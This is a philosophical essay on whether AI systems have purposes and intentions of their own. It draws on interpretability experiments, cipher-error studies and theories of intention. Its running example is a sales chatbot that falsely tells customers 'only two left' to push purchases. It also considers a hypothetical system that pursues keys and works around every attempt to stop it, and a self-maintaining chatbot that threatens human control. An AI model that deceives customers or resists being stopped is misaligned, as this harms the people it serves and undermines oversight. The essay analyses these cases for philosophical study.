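Training sometimes produces a system that competently pursues a goal its makers never asked for. Shea denies that such a goal belongs to the system just because nobody else claims it. The faulty thermostat shows why he is right. Nobody wanted the room at 35 degrees, but we don't conclude that the thermostat did, so an unwanted goal can belong to nobody. In a trained system, the goal also results from feedback that people set up, even if they can't trace a particular objective, such as a deceptive one, to its source.

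The philosopher Tom Cochrane reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026). He accepts that AI agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but argues that these are meaningless apart from the aims that people set. He compares them to a footballer's attempt to run past a defender, which makes sense only because the player wants to score, just as scoring makes sense only because people are playing football.

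The comparison works for means. The chatbot's question about how many people live in the customer's house makes sense as a step towards selling a kettle of the right size. But a misdirected goal is not a step towards the official one, and the model that picked up a useless key in a maze got no closer to the goal square. Cochrane could call this mere activity, which seems fair for an occasional detour. It would seem less fair for a system that planned for hours to get keys and worked around every attempt to stop it. Such a system would be strongly directed at keys, and people would have to treat it accordingly. Still, if it never got one, nothing would have gone wrong for the system itself, which is all Cochrane needs to deny that the goal is its own.

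Mental states are about things, and he argues that perceiving or thinking about something is a task one performs to achieve a goal. He concludes that a system with no goals of its own has no mental states, which would make today's AI systems clear examples of purposes without intentional mental states. But it is doubtful that a mental state can be about something only if one is performing a task. A woman who believes that Paris is in France still believes it while asleep, when she isn't performing any task that involves Paris. And if plants have purposes of their own, as the organisational account implies, then having such purposes isn't sufficient for having a mind.

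### Evolution, parents and shepherds

People don't choose most of their aims. Hunger and fear come from natural selection, and people get their language, and often a religion or a football team, from their families. If no aim that came from outside could be one's own, hardly anybody would have aims of their own. This weakens the case for calling the chatbot's purpose imposed, since much of its appeal comes from the thought that somebody else put the purpose there.

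One possible repair, requiring the source itself to have had a purpose, fails because an outside purpose in something's history is neither enough to make its aims someone else's nor necessary for it to lack aims of its own. The requirement does separate the shop, which wanted kettles sold when it trained the chatbot, from natural selection, which had no purpose when it produced hunger. But shepherds bred collies to herd because they wanted their sheep herded, and a collie in a city flat may still try to round up the children without doing so for any shepherd. Similarly, parents may bring up a daughter to run the family business for entirely selfish reasons, and she may come to love it. A randomly generated file that happens to contain the same weights as the kettle chatbot has no maker who gave it a purpose, but that doesn't give it purposes of its own.

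A different repair appeals to choice, since the daughter can think about the business and leave it. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes deciding whether a system has free will by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. This test does not exclude a system because of where its aims came from. It may be a good guide to which systems are responsible for what they do, but it is too strict a test for purposes in general, since a spider has a purpose in building its web even though it can't reconsider it.

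Refusals are also hard to interpret. A chatbot that refuses the shop's instruction to lie may be acting on the developer's earlier training in honesty, in which case one imposed purpose has overridden another. But if a shop assistant refuses to lie because her mother brought her up to be honest, we don't say that her honesty is her mother's.

The remaining difference is that the spider's survival depends on its success. A spider that catches nothing starves, however it came to build webs, and an exact copy of it with no past would starve too. If this dependence is what makes the purpose the spider's own, the external origin of the chatbot's purpose isn't decisive. At most, that origin is a sign that the chatbot's continued existence doesn't depend on whether it sells anything.

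Human aims pose some difficulty for this answer. A hunger striker acts for a purpose of her own, and it may kill her. Cochrane says that the mental activity of living beings develops out of the processes that keep them alive, and one could say the same of the striker's political aims. But that again explains ownership by origin, and it would also cover a language model, whose habits developed, through a vast amount of human writing, out of the activity of creatures keeping themselves alive.

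More plausibly, self-maintenance makes the striker a being for whom things can go well or badly, and such a being can then take up aims that have nothing to do with survival. Her cause is hers because she has adopted it, to her own detriment. This view still needs an account of what it is to adopt an aim, and it leaves open whether self-maintenance is the only way to become such a being.

### Tools and guide dogs

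Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent with goals, and that it aims at truth. They start from ordinary observations, for example that it understands and answers questions. They describe many objections as moves in a "game of lacks", in which a sceptic names something that a language model lacks, such as a body, wellbeing, or meaning that doesn't derive from people, and concludes that it has no mind. One reply is to reverse the argument. If goals require wellbeing and ChatGPT plainly has goals, then it has wellbeing.

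They also object to arguments that a language model is "just" one thing or another. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Likewise, if a chatbot is a tool for selling kettles, it doesn't follow that it is just a tool. A guide dog has the job people trained it to do, and it also wants to eat. Imposed purposes can therefore exist alongside purposes of one's own, so finding imposed purposes in an AI system is no evidence that it has none of its own.

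The reverse argument is riskier, because it can be no more secure than the observation it starts from. Watching a delivery robot cross a town and correct its course around roadworks gives good evidence of where it is going, but no evidence about whether arriving is good for it. Cappelen and Dever could therefore be right that language models have goals while Shea is right that the purposes are imposed, since he already accepts that AI agents act for purposes. They disagree only if having a goal requires that success or failure matter to the system. People can identify the dog's needs without first deciding whether it has goals, but it is much less clear what the corresponding evidence would be for a chatbot.

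### Biology without natural purposes

So far this section has treated organisms as the uncontroversial case of things with purposes. Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, thinks biologists should drop both ideas, which he traces to Aristotle, Kant and German romanticism. He argues that what some people see as agency and natural purpose are only historical products of natural selection. He allows that the terms can be useful as metaphors and can guide research, but thinks they add little to the understanding of evolution and tempt biologists to anthropomorphise it and to see adaptations everywhere. If he is right, living things can't serve as one side of Shea's contrast.

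Svensson's case is strong against purposes in evolution itself, because selection has no foresight and the evolution of horses was not aimed at producing them. It is weaker against purposes in organisms. Nests can still be for raising chicks if selection produced nest-building, and according to the selected effects theory, selection is the reason they have that purpose. The organisational account also relies on facts that biologists would have to explain even if they never used the word "purpose", such as how a cell replaces its enzymes.

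Biologists and philosophers have also argued about whether to treat organisms as agents with agendas. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called this way of thinking a trap because it can be hard to stop, even for someone who means it only as a metaphor. Dennett replied that he had searched Godfrey-Smith's book for biologists misled by such thinking and found none. Veit (2026), in *Agential Thinking*, agrees that such strong criticism needs actual cases, but also thinks the dangers have been discussed too little. Whoever is right, the usefulness of this thinking can't show whose purposes are involved. Game theory predicts the behaviour of insects by treating them as players with strategies, and a rival shop could predict the kettle chatbot's offers in the same way.

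### A chatbot that pays its own rent

The organisational account suggests that a machine on Shea's path might be a version of the kettle chatbot that runs on a rented server and has its own bank account. It would order and sell kettles, pay the rent, replace damaged copies of its weights, and retrain itself on whichever replies brought in money. The people who set it up would have died, and nobody would collect the profit. If it couldn't pay, the server company would wipe the disk.

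The phrase "Only two left" now helps to maintain the program that produces it, and the program maintains the weights that generate the phrase. Different parts of the program do different jobs. The standard of success no longer depends on what a shop wants, because a fall in sales threatens the program whether or not anyone minds. Complete self-sufficiency is too much to require, since even a tapeworm has no gut and relies on its host to digest its food. But it is unclear how much is enough, and one could object that the program makes none of its own hardware and relies on a power station. The program would still have a fairly good claim to a purpose of its own, of roughly the kind a plant has, without needing any beliefs about kettles or customers.

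Haseltine (2026), in *A New Form Of Life*, claims that AI is already alive by any working definition that draws on biology. Shea says that at present only life has purposes of its own, but Shea's contrast depends on how a system's behaviour relates to the system. A definition of life that leaves out this relation doesn't help show that AI systems have purposes of their own. For example, calling the ordinary kettle chatbot alive wouldn't make its sales maintain it.

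In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini argues that strong agency of the biological sort could emerge in digital systems without high intelligence, and considers this a more plausible and nearer danger than uncontrollable superintelligence. Shea thinks people can still choose to make AI systems ever more powerful as tools while leaving living things as the only source of purpose. But this choice may be hard to notice, as in the case of the rent-paying chatbot. A business might give a program a bank account to save staff time, automatic repairs to prevent breakdowns, and continual retraining to keep up with its customers, without deciding to build something with purposes of its own.

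## If the mechanism is fully known, is there anything left for a purpose to explain?

Suppose engineers could trace every calculation that leads the kettle chatbot to say "only two left". They could then predict its replies without mentioning sales, and their predictions would be the same whether the purpose of selling belonged to the chatbot or to the shop. This could suggest that purposes are only a temporary explanation, useful until the engineers finish their work.

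In one sense, developers know the whole mechanism, because they have every weight and could write the network out as one enormous mathematical function. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, argue that such a description would not explain what a model does in a particular case. To find the parts that matter, researchers rely on the philosopher James Woodward's idea that one thing directly causes another if changing the first, while holding everything else fixed, would change the second or its probability.

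### How researchers take a model apart

A single unit in a neural network often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for parts that are easier to interpret. They may train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce what a section of the model does using a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. They then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so a feature that responds to mentions of rabbits gets the label "rabbit".

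A feature's label is only a hypothesis until someone changes the feature and observes the output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) did this with Qwen-3, a family of open models, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. When the 14-billion-parameter version is given "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" become active before it writes "an". Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" in cases where they had chosen it correctly, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases where they had wrongly chosen something else.

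As in the maze experiment, finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner use the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond does not represent the word.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. They asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" by the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only on reaching the end.

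The researchers then altered the features. Suppressing "rabbit" made the line more likely to end in "habit", with the earlier words changed to fit. They also injected a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, into other poems. One couplet began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model had continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers tried the intervention at each position in the carrot poem, it worked only at the line break.

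Knowing that a feature at the line break raised the probability of "like a starving" is no reason to drop the phrase "in order to rhyme". The feature represents the word that will end the line, it became active because that word rhymes, and it influences the earlier words so that the ending fits. These facts make it true that the model wrote "like a starving" in order to reach a rhyme. A model that hit on "rabbit" at the last moment could have produced the same couplet, but it would not have written the earlier words in order to rhyme. The experiment therefore supports the explanation by purpose and shows how the purpose works, though whether such a plan amounts to an intention is a further question.

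The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some features. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) also points out that nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on the same model.

Experiments on open models show that a model can rhyme without planning in this way. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if a representation of the planned word causes it both to produce that word and to write a context that leads up to it. They altered the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line. In the larger Qwen-3 models, this changed the final rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the new wording before it suited the new rhyme no better than the old wording had. These models mostly write the second line with little planning and look back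 to the first line for the sound to match only near the end, so usually only the last word is there to rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63 per cent of completions when they did this at the best layer. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched, because they kept relying on the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a similar contrast between the smaller Gemma2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In two even smaller models, Jacopin found that intervening at the line break had no effect, and that only intervening just before the rhyming word could redirect the rhyme.

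### The warbler and the general's car

Even a complete account of how a model works leaves out how it came to work that way. The biologist Ernst Mayr made this point in 1961 about a warbler that left Mayr's summer home in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The days had grown shorter, which made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass had arrived that night. Mayr called these proximate causes. A physiologist could describe every nerve and hormone involved without mentioning what Mayr called the ultimate causes. Warblers eat insects, which are scarce in a New Hampshire winter, so natural selection had favoured birds that flew south.

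The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a similar distinction for individual events. A terrorist wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car, and when the general turns the key the next day, the bomb explodes and kills him. Turning the key is the triggering cause of the explosion. The terrorist's wiring is the structuring cause, which explains why turning the key set off a bomb instead of starting the engine. In the same way, a customer's hesitation triggers the kettle chatbot's message "only two left", and the training that rewarded purchases explains why hesitation has that effect.

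These two kinds of explanation are compatible, because training affects today's reply only through the weights it produced. Knowing the training history doesn't improve a prediction made from the weights, as the example of the chatbot's randomly generated duplicate showed, but the history explains why the network has those weights.

Engineers could also trace the training, update by update, but a list of several billion adjustments would not by itself explain why the phrase survived. To find that out, they would have to ask which effects of the phrase had raised the reward, and those effects would be its selected function. The purpose is a pattern among the efficient causes, which people can miss even when they have recorded every cause.

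Mayr's division is less clear for a chatbot that its owner retrains every week on its latest conversations. This week's sales result from how the chatbot works now, and next week they will be part of why it works as it does. Critics of Mayr have raised the same difficulty about animals, whose behaviour can change the selection pressures they face. One event can help answer both of Mayr's questions, but the questions remain distinct.

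### Does the arithmetic leave a plan anything to do?

The distinction between history and present workings does not help with the rabbit example, because the "rabbit" features were active while the model was doing the calculations that produced the line. If those calculations were enough to produce the line, it is not obvious what the plan contributed.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument, which he applied to theories of the mind. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. A mental cause distinct from the physical one would then be redundant, unless the event had two complete causes, as when two fatal bullets hit a man at once. It is hard to believe that this happens every time somebody raises an arm. Kim concluded that a mental state either is identical to a physical cause or causes nothing.

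The argument also applies to the couplet. The numbers in the network at the line break, together with the weights and the random draws, determine every later word, which seems to leave nothing for "the plan to end on *rabbit*" to explain. Dretske illustrated a similar worry about meaning with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she is singing means something, but the glass would have broken even if the word had meant nothing.

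The same plan to end on "rabbit" could consist of different numbers in another poem or another model. So even if the plan in this couplet is just those numbers, planning to end on "rabbit" is not the same thing as having any one set of numbers.

Woodward's account of causation suggests a better reply, which an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo illustrates. A pigeon trained to peck at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but the bird would also have pecked at crimson, and it would not have pecked at blue. The cause to cite is therefore the triangle's redness, because changing whether the triangle is red changes what the pigeon does, while changing the shade of red does not.

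By the same test, we should cite the plan if somewhat different numbers carrying the same plan would still have led the model to end the line in "rabbit", and a different plan would have led to a different ending. Anthropic's experiment gives some evidence for this, because the "green" feature came from one poem and usually worked in others, where the surrounding activity was different. But the higher-level explanation is not always the right one. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding error in the hardware may determine which one the model writes, and in that case we should cite the rounding error.

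The philosopher Michael Baumgartner objected that this reply breaks Woodward's own rule. Under that rule, we test whether the plan is a cause by changing it while holding everything else fixed, but nobody can change the plan without changing the numbers that make it up. Woodward answered that the rule applies only to things that can vary independently. This seems right, because we can establish that heavy rain caused a flood without asking what would have happened if the rain had been light and every drop had fallen just the same.

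If Kim's exclusion argument rules out plans, it also rules out features, weights and everything else researchers find inside a model. A defender of Kim could still say that the numbers produce the line, whereas the plan is only convenient to mention. But the numbers exist as electrical charges in a computer chip, so by the same reasoning only the charges produce the line. Someone who thinks that features explain a model's output therefore cannot consistently use the argument against the model's goals.

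### What the low-level account misses

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers grants that one could in principle predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm and its surroundings. But he thinks that people might be unable to understand such an account, that it would not explain why the system acted, and that it might miss generalisations.

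The third weakness would remain even if engineers had unlimited time. Suppose two shops train chatbots from different starting models, and both become directed at selling kettles. Traces of their calculations might have nothing in common. But the description "directed at sales" fits both, and it lets us predict that each will try another approach if a customer already has a kettle. An engineer with only the traces could predict each reply without noticing that both chatbots were directed at sales.

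*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler example, the cash register, taken from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A register gives the same total in whatever order the cashier scans the shopping. We could trace its circuits for each order separately and find the same total every time. We can explain all the cases at once by saying that the machine is for adding and that order makes no difference to addition.

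Chalmers defends explanations in terms of goals and models of the world, which he counts as generalised versions of desires and beliefs. He applies these terms even to a thermostat, so they need not involve a mind. He also calls himself an explanatory pluralist and accepts that an algorithmic account will often predict better. His argument does not show that what a system was *trained* to do explains anything about it now. To show that, we need a case in which someone worked out a system's behaviour from its training task.

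### Predicting errors from the training task

Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds each year, do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed studying language models the same way, by asking what problem training shaped them to solve. They called this the teleological approach. Since the main training task was to predict internet text, they expected models to do better when the right answer was probable text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

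They tested this with a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Anyone who can decode one message this way can decode any other, however strange. But a text predictor in effect looks for the output with the highest value of

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first term on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the answer is as ordinary text. If the model represented the cipher perfectly, every wrong answer would score zero on the first term and the second would not matter. But suppose its representation is slightly inexact, so that the correct but odd sentence scores 0.9 for fit and a more natural near miss scores 0.1. If the near miss is 20 times more probable as text, it wins with a score of 0.1 × 20 = 2, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the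 correct sentence. The researchers claim only that models' errors should look as if the models carried out this calculation, not that they actually do.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but 13 per cent when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In one message of intermediate difficulty, it changed the unlikely name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". Ku and colleagues report the same pattern when GPT-4 counted letters. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, a number that people write less often.

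McCoy and colleagues made these predictions without tracing anything inside the model. Someone who thought of GPT-4 only as a cipher decoder would have had no reason to make them. The results also suggest that an old function can still affect a system that people now use for something else, which bears on whether a chatbot is still a next-word predictor. McCoy and colleagues compare this to human back pain, which biologists have partly blamed on a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

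The figures for GPT-4 are now out of date. Many of the same researchers later tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which the company had trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, also found traces of the effect in a task the model performed almost perfectly, forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words. The model used far more tokens on the second-letter version, which is rarer. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites similar results for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, which handled common alphabet shifts well and rarer ones less accurately.

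More recent models can decode an ordinary message. In April 2026 the programmer Al Sweigart gave one to several chatbots, and GPT-5.2 Instant, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro all succeeded (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). The message was a single sensible sentence in the most common version of the cipher, so it did not test improbable answers. On the related task of counting letters, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports an average accuracy for six models of 80.3 per cent without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with extensive reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes with or without reasoning. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions of these tasks would be harder for models than others, and accuracy cannot show such a difference in a model that gets everything right.

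### Just-so stories

People can easily invent a purpose after the fact. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused other evolutionary biologists of doing this by assuming every trait was an adaptation and replacing each failed explanation with another. Critics call such explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, such as the leopard's spots. McCoy and colleagues cite the criticism and say they do not expect training goals to explain everything about a model.

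Their study of o1 shows how the problem can arise. They had reasons to expect either result, since training in reasoning might remove the sensitivity to probability, or earlier training in prediction might preserve it. They found that o1 scored higher but remained sensitive to probability, and took both findings to fit the teleological approach. They may be right, but a result gives an account much less support if the account could also have accommodated the opposite result. The original study is more convincing because the researchers predicted which versions of a task would be harder. They also ruled out the possibility that the models could not tell how words were spelled, since both models scored over 99 per cent on a spelling test.

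A further reason for caution is that people like explanations by purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short driving scenes and asked them to explain what one of the cars did. Another 382 people rated the explanations. They judged explanations by purpose significantly better than explanations of how things could have gone otherwise, such as "if the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped". The best predictor of how good and how trustworthy people found an explanation was how much it seemed to be about purpose. Participants were just as likely to mention mental states when the driver was a machine as when it was a person.

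The study did not show that people prefer purposes to mechanisms, and the preference it did find may be sensible. As Gyevnar and colleagues point out, someone who intends to drive home would get there even if the usual road were closed, so citing a goal can tell us what would happen in other circumstances. But adults under time pressure sometimes accept purposes even for inanimate processes. "It said that to make the sale" sounds like a good explanation of the chatbot's behaviour, but that is therefore very weak evidence that the explanation is true.

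A claim about purpose must rule out some results, and which ones depends on the kind of purpose. If a model chose the words of a line to reach a rhyme, changing its internal representation of the rhyme should change those words to fit. This happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku but not in Qwen-3. If a model's errors come from how often each cipher appeared in its training data, a small model trained on text with many two-place shifts and hardly any 13-place ones should be better at two-place shifts. If it were still better at 13-place shifts, that explanation would be wrong.

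The shop could run a similar test on "only two left" by training a second copy of the chatbot in the same way, but giving rewards at random instead of for purchases. If the phrase became just as common in that copy, purchases were not the reason training kept it, and selling kettles is not the phrase's selected function.

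## What would a system need, beyond a purpose, to have an intention?

Suppose the shop ran that test and the phrase became common only in the copy rewarded for purchases. Selling kettles would then be the selected function of "only two left". But a harmless fly's stripes also have a selected function, and the fly doesn't intend to fool anyone. Philosophers disagree about what else an intention requires. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes about language models to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Elizabeth Anscombe, Donald Davidson, Michael Bratman and Daniel Dennett each give an account of intention, and their requirements differ so much that a chatbot could have intentions on one account and lack them on another.

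O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, suggests that an intentional agent needs enough flexibility to give up. A bee that senses nectar behind glass and keeps flying at the glass, whatever evidence it gets that the way is blocked, lacks this flexibility. An intentional agent must be able to revise its information, have desires that this information can hold in check, and have some independence from the desires that nature or a designer gave it. A cat that stalks a pigeon and retreats when a dog appears has this sort of flexibility, even if it never thinks of the dog as a reason to retreat. A child who leaves an apple alone because it belongs to a friend does think of that as a reason. O'Brien is inclined to count both as intentional agents. A chatbot that still tells customers "only two left" after they have paid is more like the bee.

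### Knowing what one is doing

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe held that an action is intentional if we can ask "Why?" about it in the sense that calls for the agent's reason. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. If someone asks why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can reply that he didn't know he was, and the question no longer applies. This single action is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank". He also knows without observation that he is sawing, whereas a bystander has to look.

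The chatbot's reply can also be described in several ways, as recommending a kettle, mentioning the stock or stating a falsehood. A chatbot without access to the stock records might recommend the kettle intentionally, but it could not intentionally state a falsehood if it had no idea that the claim was false.

A chatbot will readily give a reason for what it said, but this is weak evidence that it knows why it said it, because it has learned from countless examples of people explaining themselves. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes better evidence. Researchers trained language models to make risky choices, using examples that never mentioned risk, and the models could then describe this tendency. But a system could know its habits without knowing what it is doing now, just as a man may know that he often whistles at work and not notice when he is doing it.

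A model explaining its earlier reply can reread it, as a bystander could. While the conversation continues, the model can also draw on the internal activity that helped produce the reply, so it might have a source of knowledge that the bystander lacks. Researchers could test whether it uses this source by altering the activity, leaving the text unchanged, and seeing whether the explanation changes.

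Anscombe's account draws a fairly clear line between what people do intentionally and what they merely bring about. She thought that animals also have intentions, although they can't express them, but the line is much vaguer for animals. A chatbot speaks fluently about its reasons but may not be reporting anything, so it is hard to know whether people or animals are the better guide to its case.

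### A belief and a desire that cause the action

Davidson argued in 1963 that someone acts for a reason when a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, causes the action. Suppose a shop assistant truthfully says "only two left". She wants to inform the customer and also wants the commission. Either desire would make sense of her remark, but her reason for making it is whichever one caused it.

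The desire and belief must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar case from the philosophical literature, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.

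The same thing could happen inside a chatbot. Suppose the network represents a purchase as the goal and the customer's belief that stock is low as a means to it. The second representation might make words about low stock more probable merely by association, just as a story about rabbits makes the word "carrot" more probable. The chatbot would then say "only two left" because of its goal and its belief, but not intentionally, just as the climber did not let go intentionally. Researchers could test for this by changing the network's estimate of how the customer would react. If the phrase stayed just as common, association would be the better explanation.

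Language models seem to have something like beliefs, one half of Davidson's pair. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Using a probe, researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. They also trained a model on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, and it played equally well in games that began with the fourth, so it had not just memorised games. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to count as having desires.

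Desires are easier to find in language agents, programs that store a model's goals, plans and observations as sentences and feed them back to it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of the mind imply that such systems can have beliefs and desires. The clearest exception is psychofunctionalism, which may require a closer match to the inner organisation of human minds. A stored sentence such as "Goal: sell the kettle" can affect what the agent does next, but whether it plays the role of a desire depends on how the network uses it, and the network may be responding mostly to something else in the text.

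Some philosophers object that Davidson's causal account leaves no role for the agent. O'Brien imagines a computer whose designer gave it a desire-like state. By chance, the computer suppresses this state 80 per cent of the time and acts on it otherwise. This reduces the designer's control, but it isn't clear that it gives the computer any. Defenders of the account reply that a person's mental states belong to the person and guide the action as it unfolds. The objection is as serious for people as for machines, so it can't show that only machines lack intentions.

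For Davidson, behaviour with a purpose is intentional only if a belief and a desire cause it in the right way. In principle, this condition sharply separates intentional behaviour from other purposeful behaviour, but nobody has managed to define "the right way", and Davidson said he despaired of doing so.

### Plans that hold

Bratman thought that an intention is more than a desire combined with a belief. Someone can want to eat cake and also want to lose weight, but a rational person doesn't intend to meet a friend for lunch and also intend to be on a plane at that time. Someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the roles that Bratman gave to intentions. The agent has to work out how to do what it intends, it rules out conflicting intentions, and it keeps track of whether its attempts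 succeed. It need not intend every side effect it expects.

A good test would be for a customer to ask for six kettles just after the chatbot has said "only two left". If the chatbot planned to make the customer believe that claim, taking the order would undermine the plan, so we would expect it to invent a delivery or at least hesitate. If it simply takes the order, the earlier sentence probably wasn't part of a plan about what the customer believes.

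*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) questions whether chatbots commit themselves to anything. Theories like Bratman's explain commitment by the limits of human reasoning, since people can't reconsider everything at every moment. Chatbots instead use reinforcement learning to approximate the best choice, and it is unclear whether this commits them to a particular outcome. But a model's earlier words remain in the conversation and affect later ones. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents often write a list of steps and then follow it, revising the plan when a test fails. Relying on a written record need not rule out having plans, since a forgetful person who relies on a diary still has them.

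In *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams describes five typical features of human intentions. They direct behaviour rather than describe the world, can concern the distant future, can leave details open, involve commitment, and feed into further planning. He then looks for these features in two kinds of internal state that other researchers have found inside language models.

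One kind is the function vector, a pattern of activity that represents a task. If a model reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", it continues with "down". Researchers extracted the pattern that seemed to represent the task of finding opposites and inserted it while the model was processing the single word "common". The model answered "rare". The other kind consists of features that promote a particular output, such as the "rabbit" features that shaped a line of verse before the model wrote it.

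Williams calls the result a mixed bag. Both kinds of state can represent things abstractly and concern words some way ahead, and both seem to direct behaviour. It is less certain that directing behaviour is their *function*, because a model in pre-training predicts existing text rather than writing its own. A state that now drives the model's words may have survived only because it helped with prediction. This doubt is weaker for a model like the kettle chatbot, which was rewarded in training for its own replies.

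The states meet the commitment requirement least well. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain that a rhyming word the model did not choose can still influence how it writes the line, which Williams takes to be unlike a settled intention. They reply that people also plan with alternatives in mind. Someone driving to a popular restaurant may choose a road that passes a second restaurant in case the first is full. This is a fair point, but a fallback should take over only when the main plan runs into trouble. A model that switched between rhymes when nothing had gone wrong would be undecided.

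Williams doubts that there is a clean yes-or-no answer to whether a model has intentions, since a state can have some of the five features and lack others. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) measures commitment without modeling the agent's states of mind. It treats an agent as committed to a goal if a score, the "intention quotient", stays high until the goal is achieved or becomes infeasible. A homing torpedo might do well on such a measure, but for Bratman, persistence is only part of intention. Intentions also constrain an agent's other plans, and the torpedo has no other plans.

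### Are the patterns real?

According to Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. Critics object that this makes having a mind depend on the observer. Dennett answered in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern exists if the data can be described more efficiently than by a complete list, whether or not anybody has noticed the pattern. For example, a picture might consist of 10,000 black and white dots that form ten stripes, except for 100 dots of the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 10,000 binary digits, while describing the stripes and giving the positions of the wrong dots takes about 1,400. By Dennett's test the stripes are therefore a real pattern, even though the picture does not match them exactly.

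Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are real as patterns in people's behaviour. He accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same person's behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which of them was right. Philosophers who think beliefs are definite states inside the head find this hard to accept, because they think the correct account of someone's beliefs is the one that matches those states.

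Ned Block objected by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would talk as well as a person and we could predict it in the same way, but it would only be looking up replies in a table, and Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. One response is that there are far too many possible conversations for anyone to build it. A language model has nowhere near enough weights to be such a table, so its success in conversation is good evidence of organised internal workings, though those workings might not be beliefs and desires.

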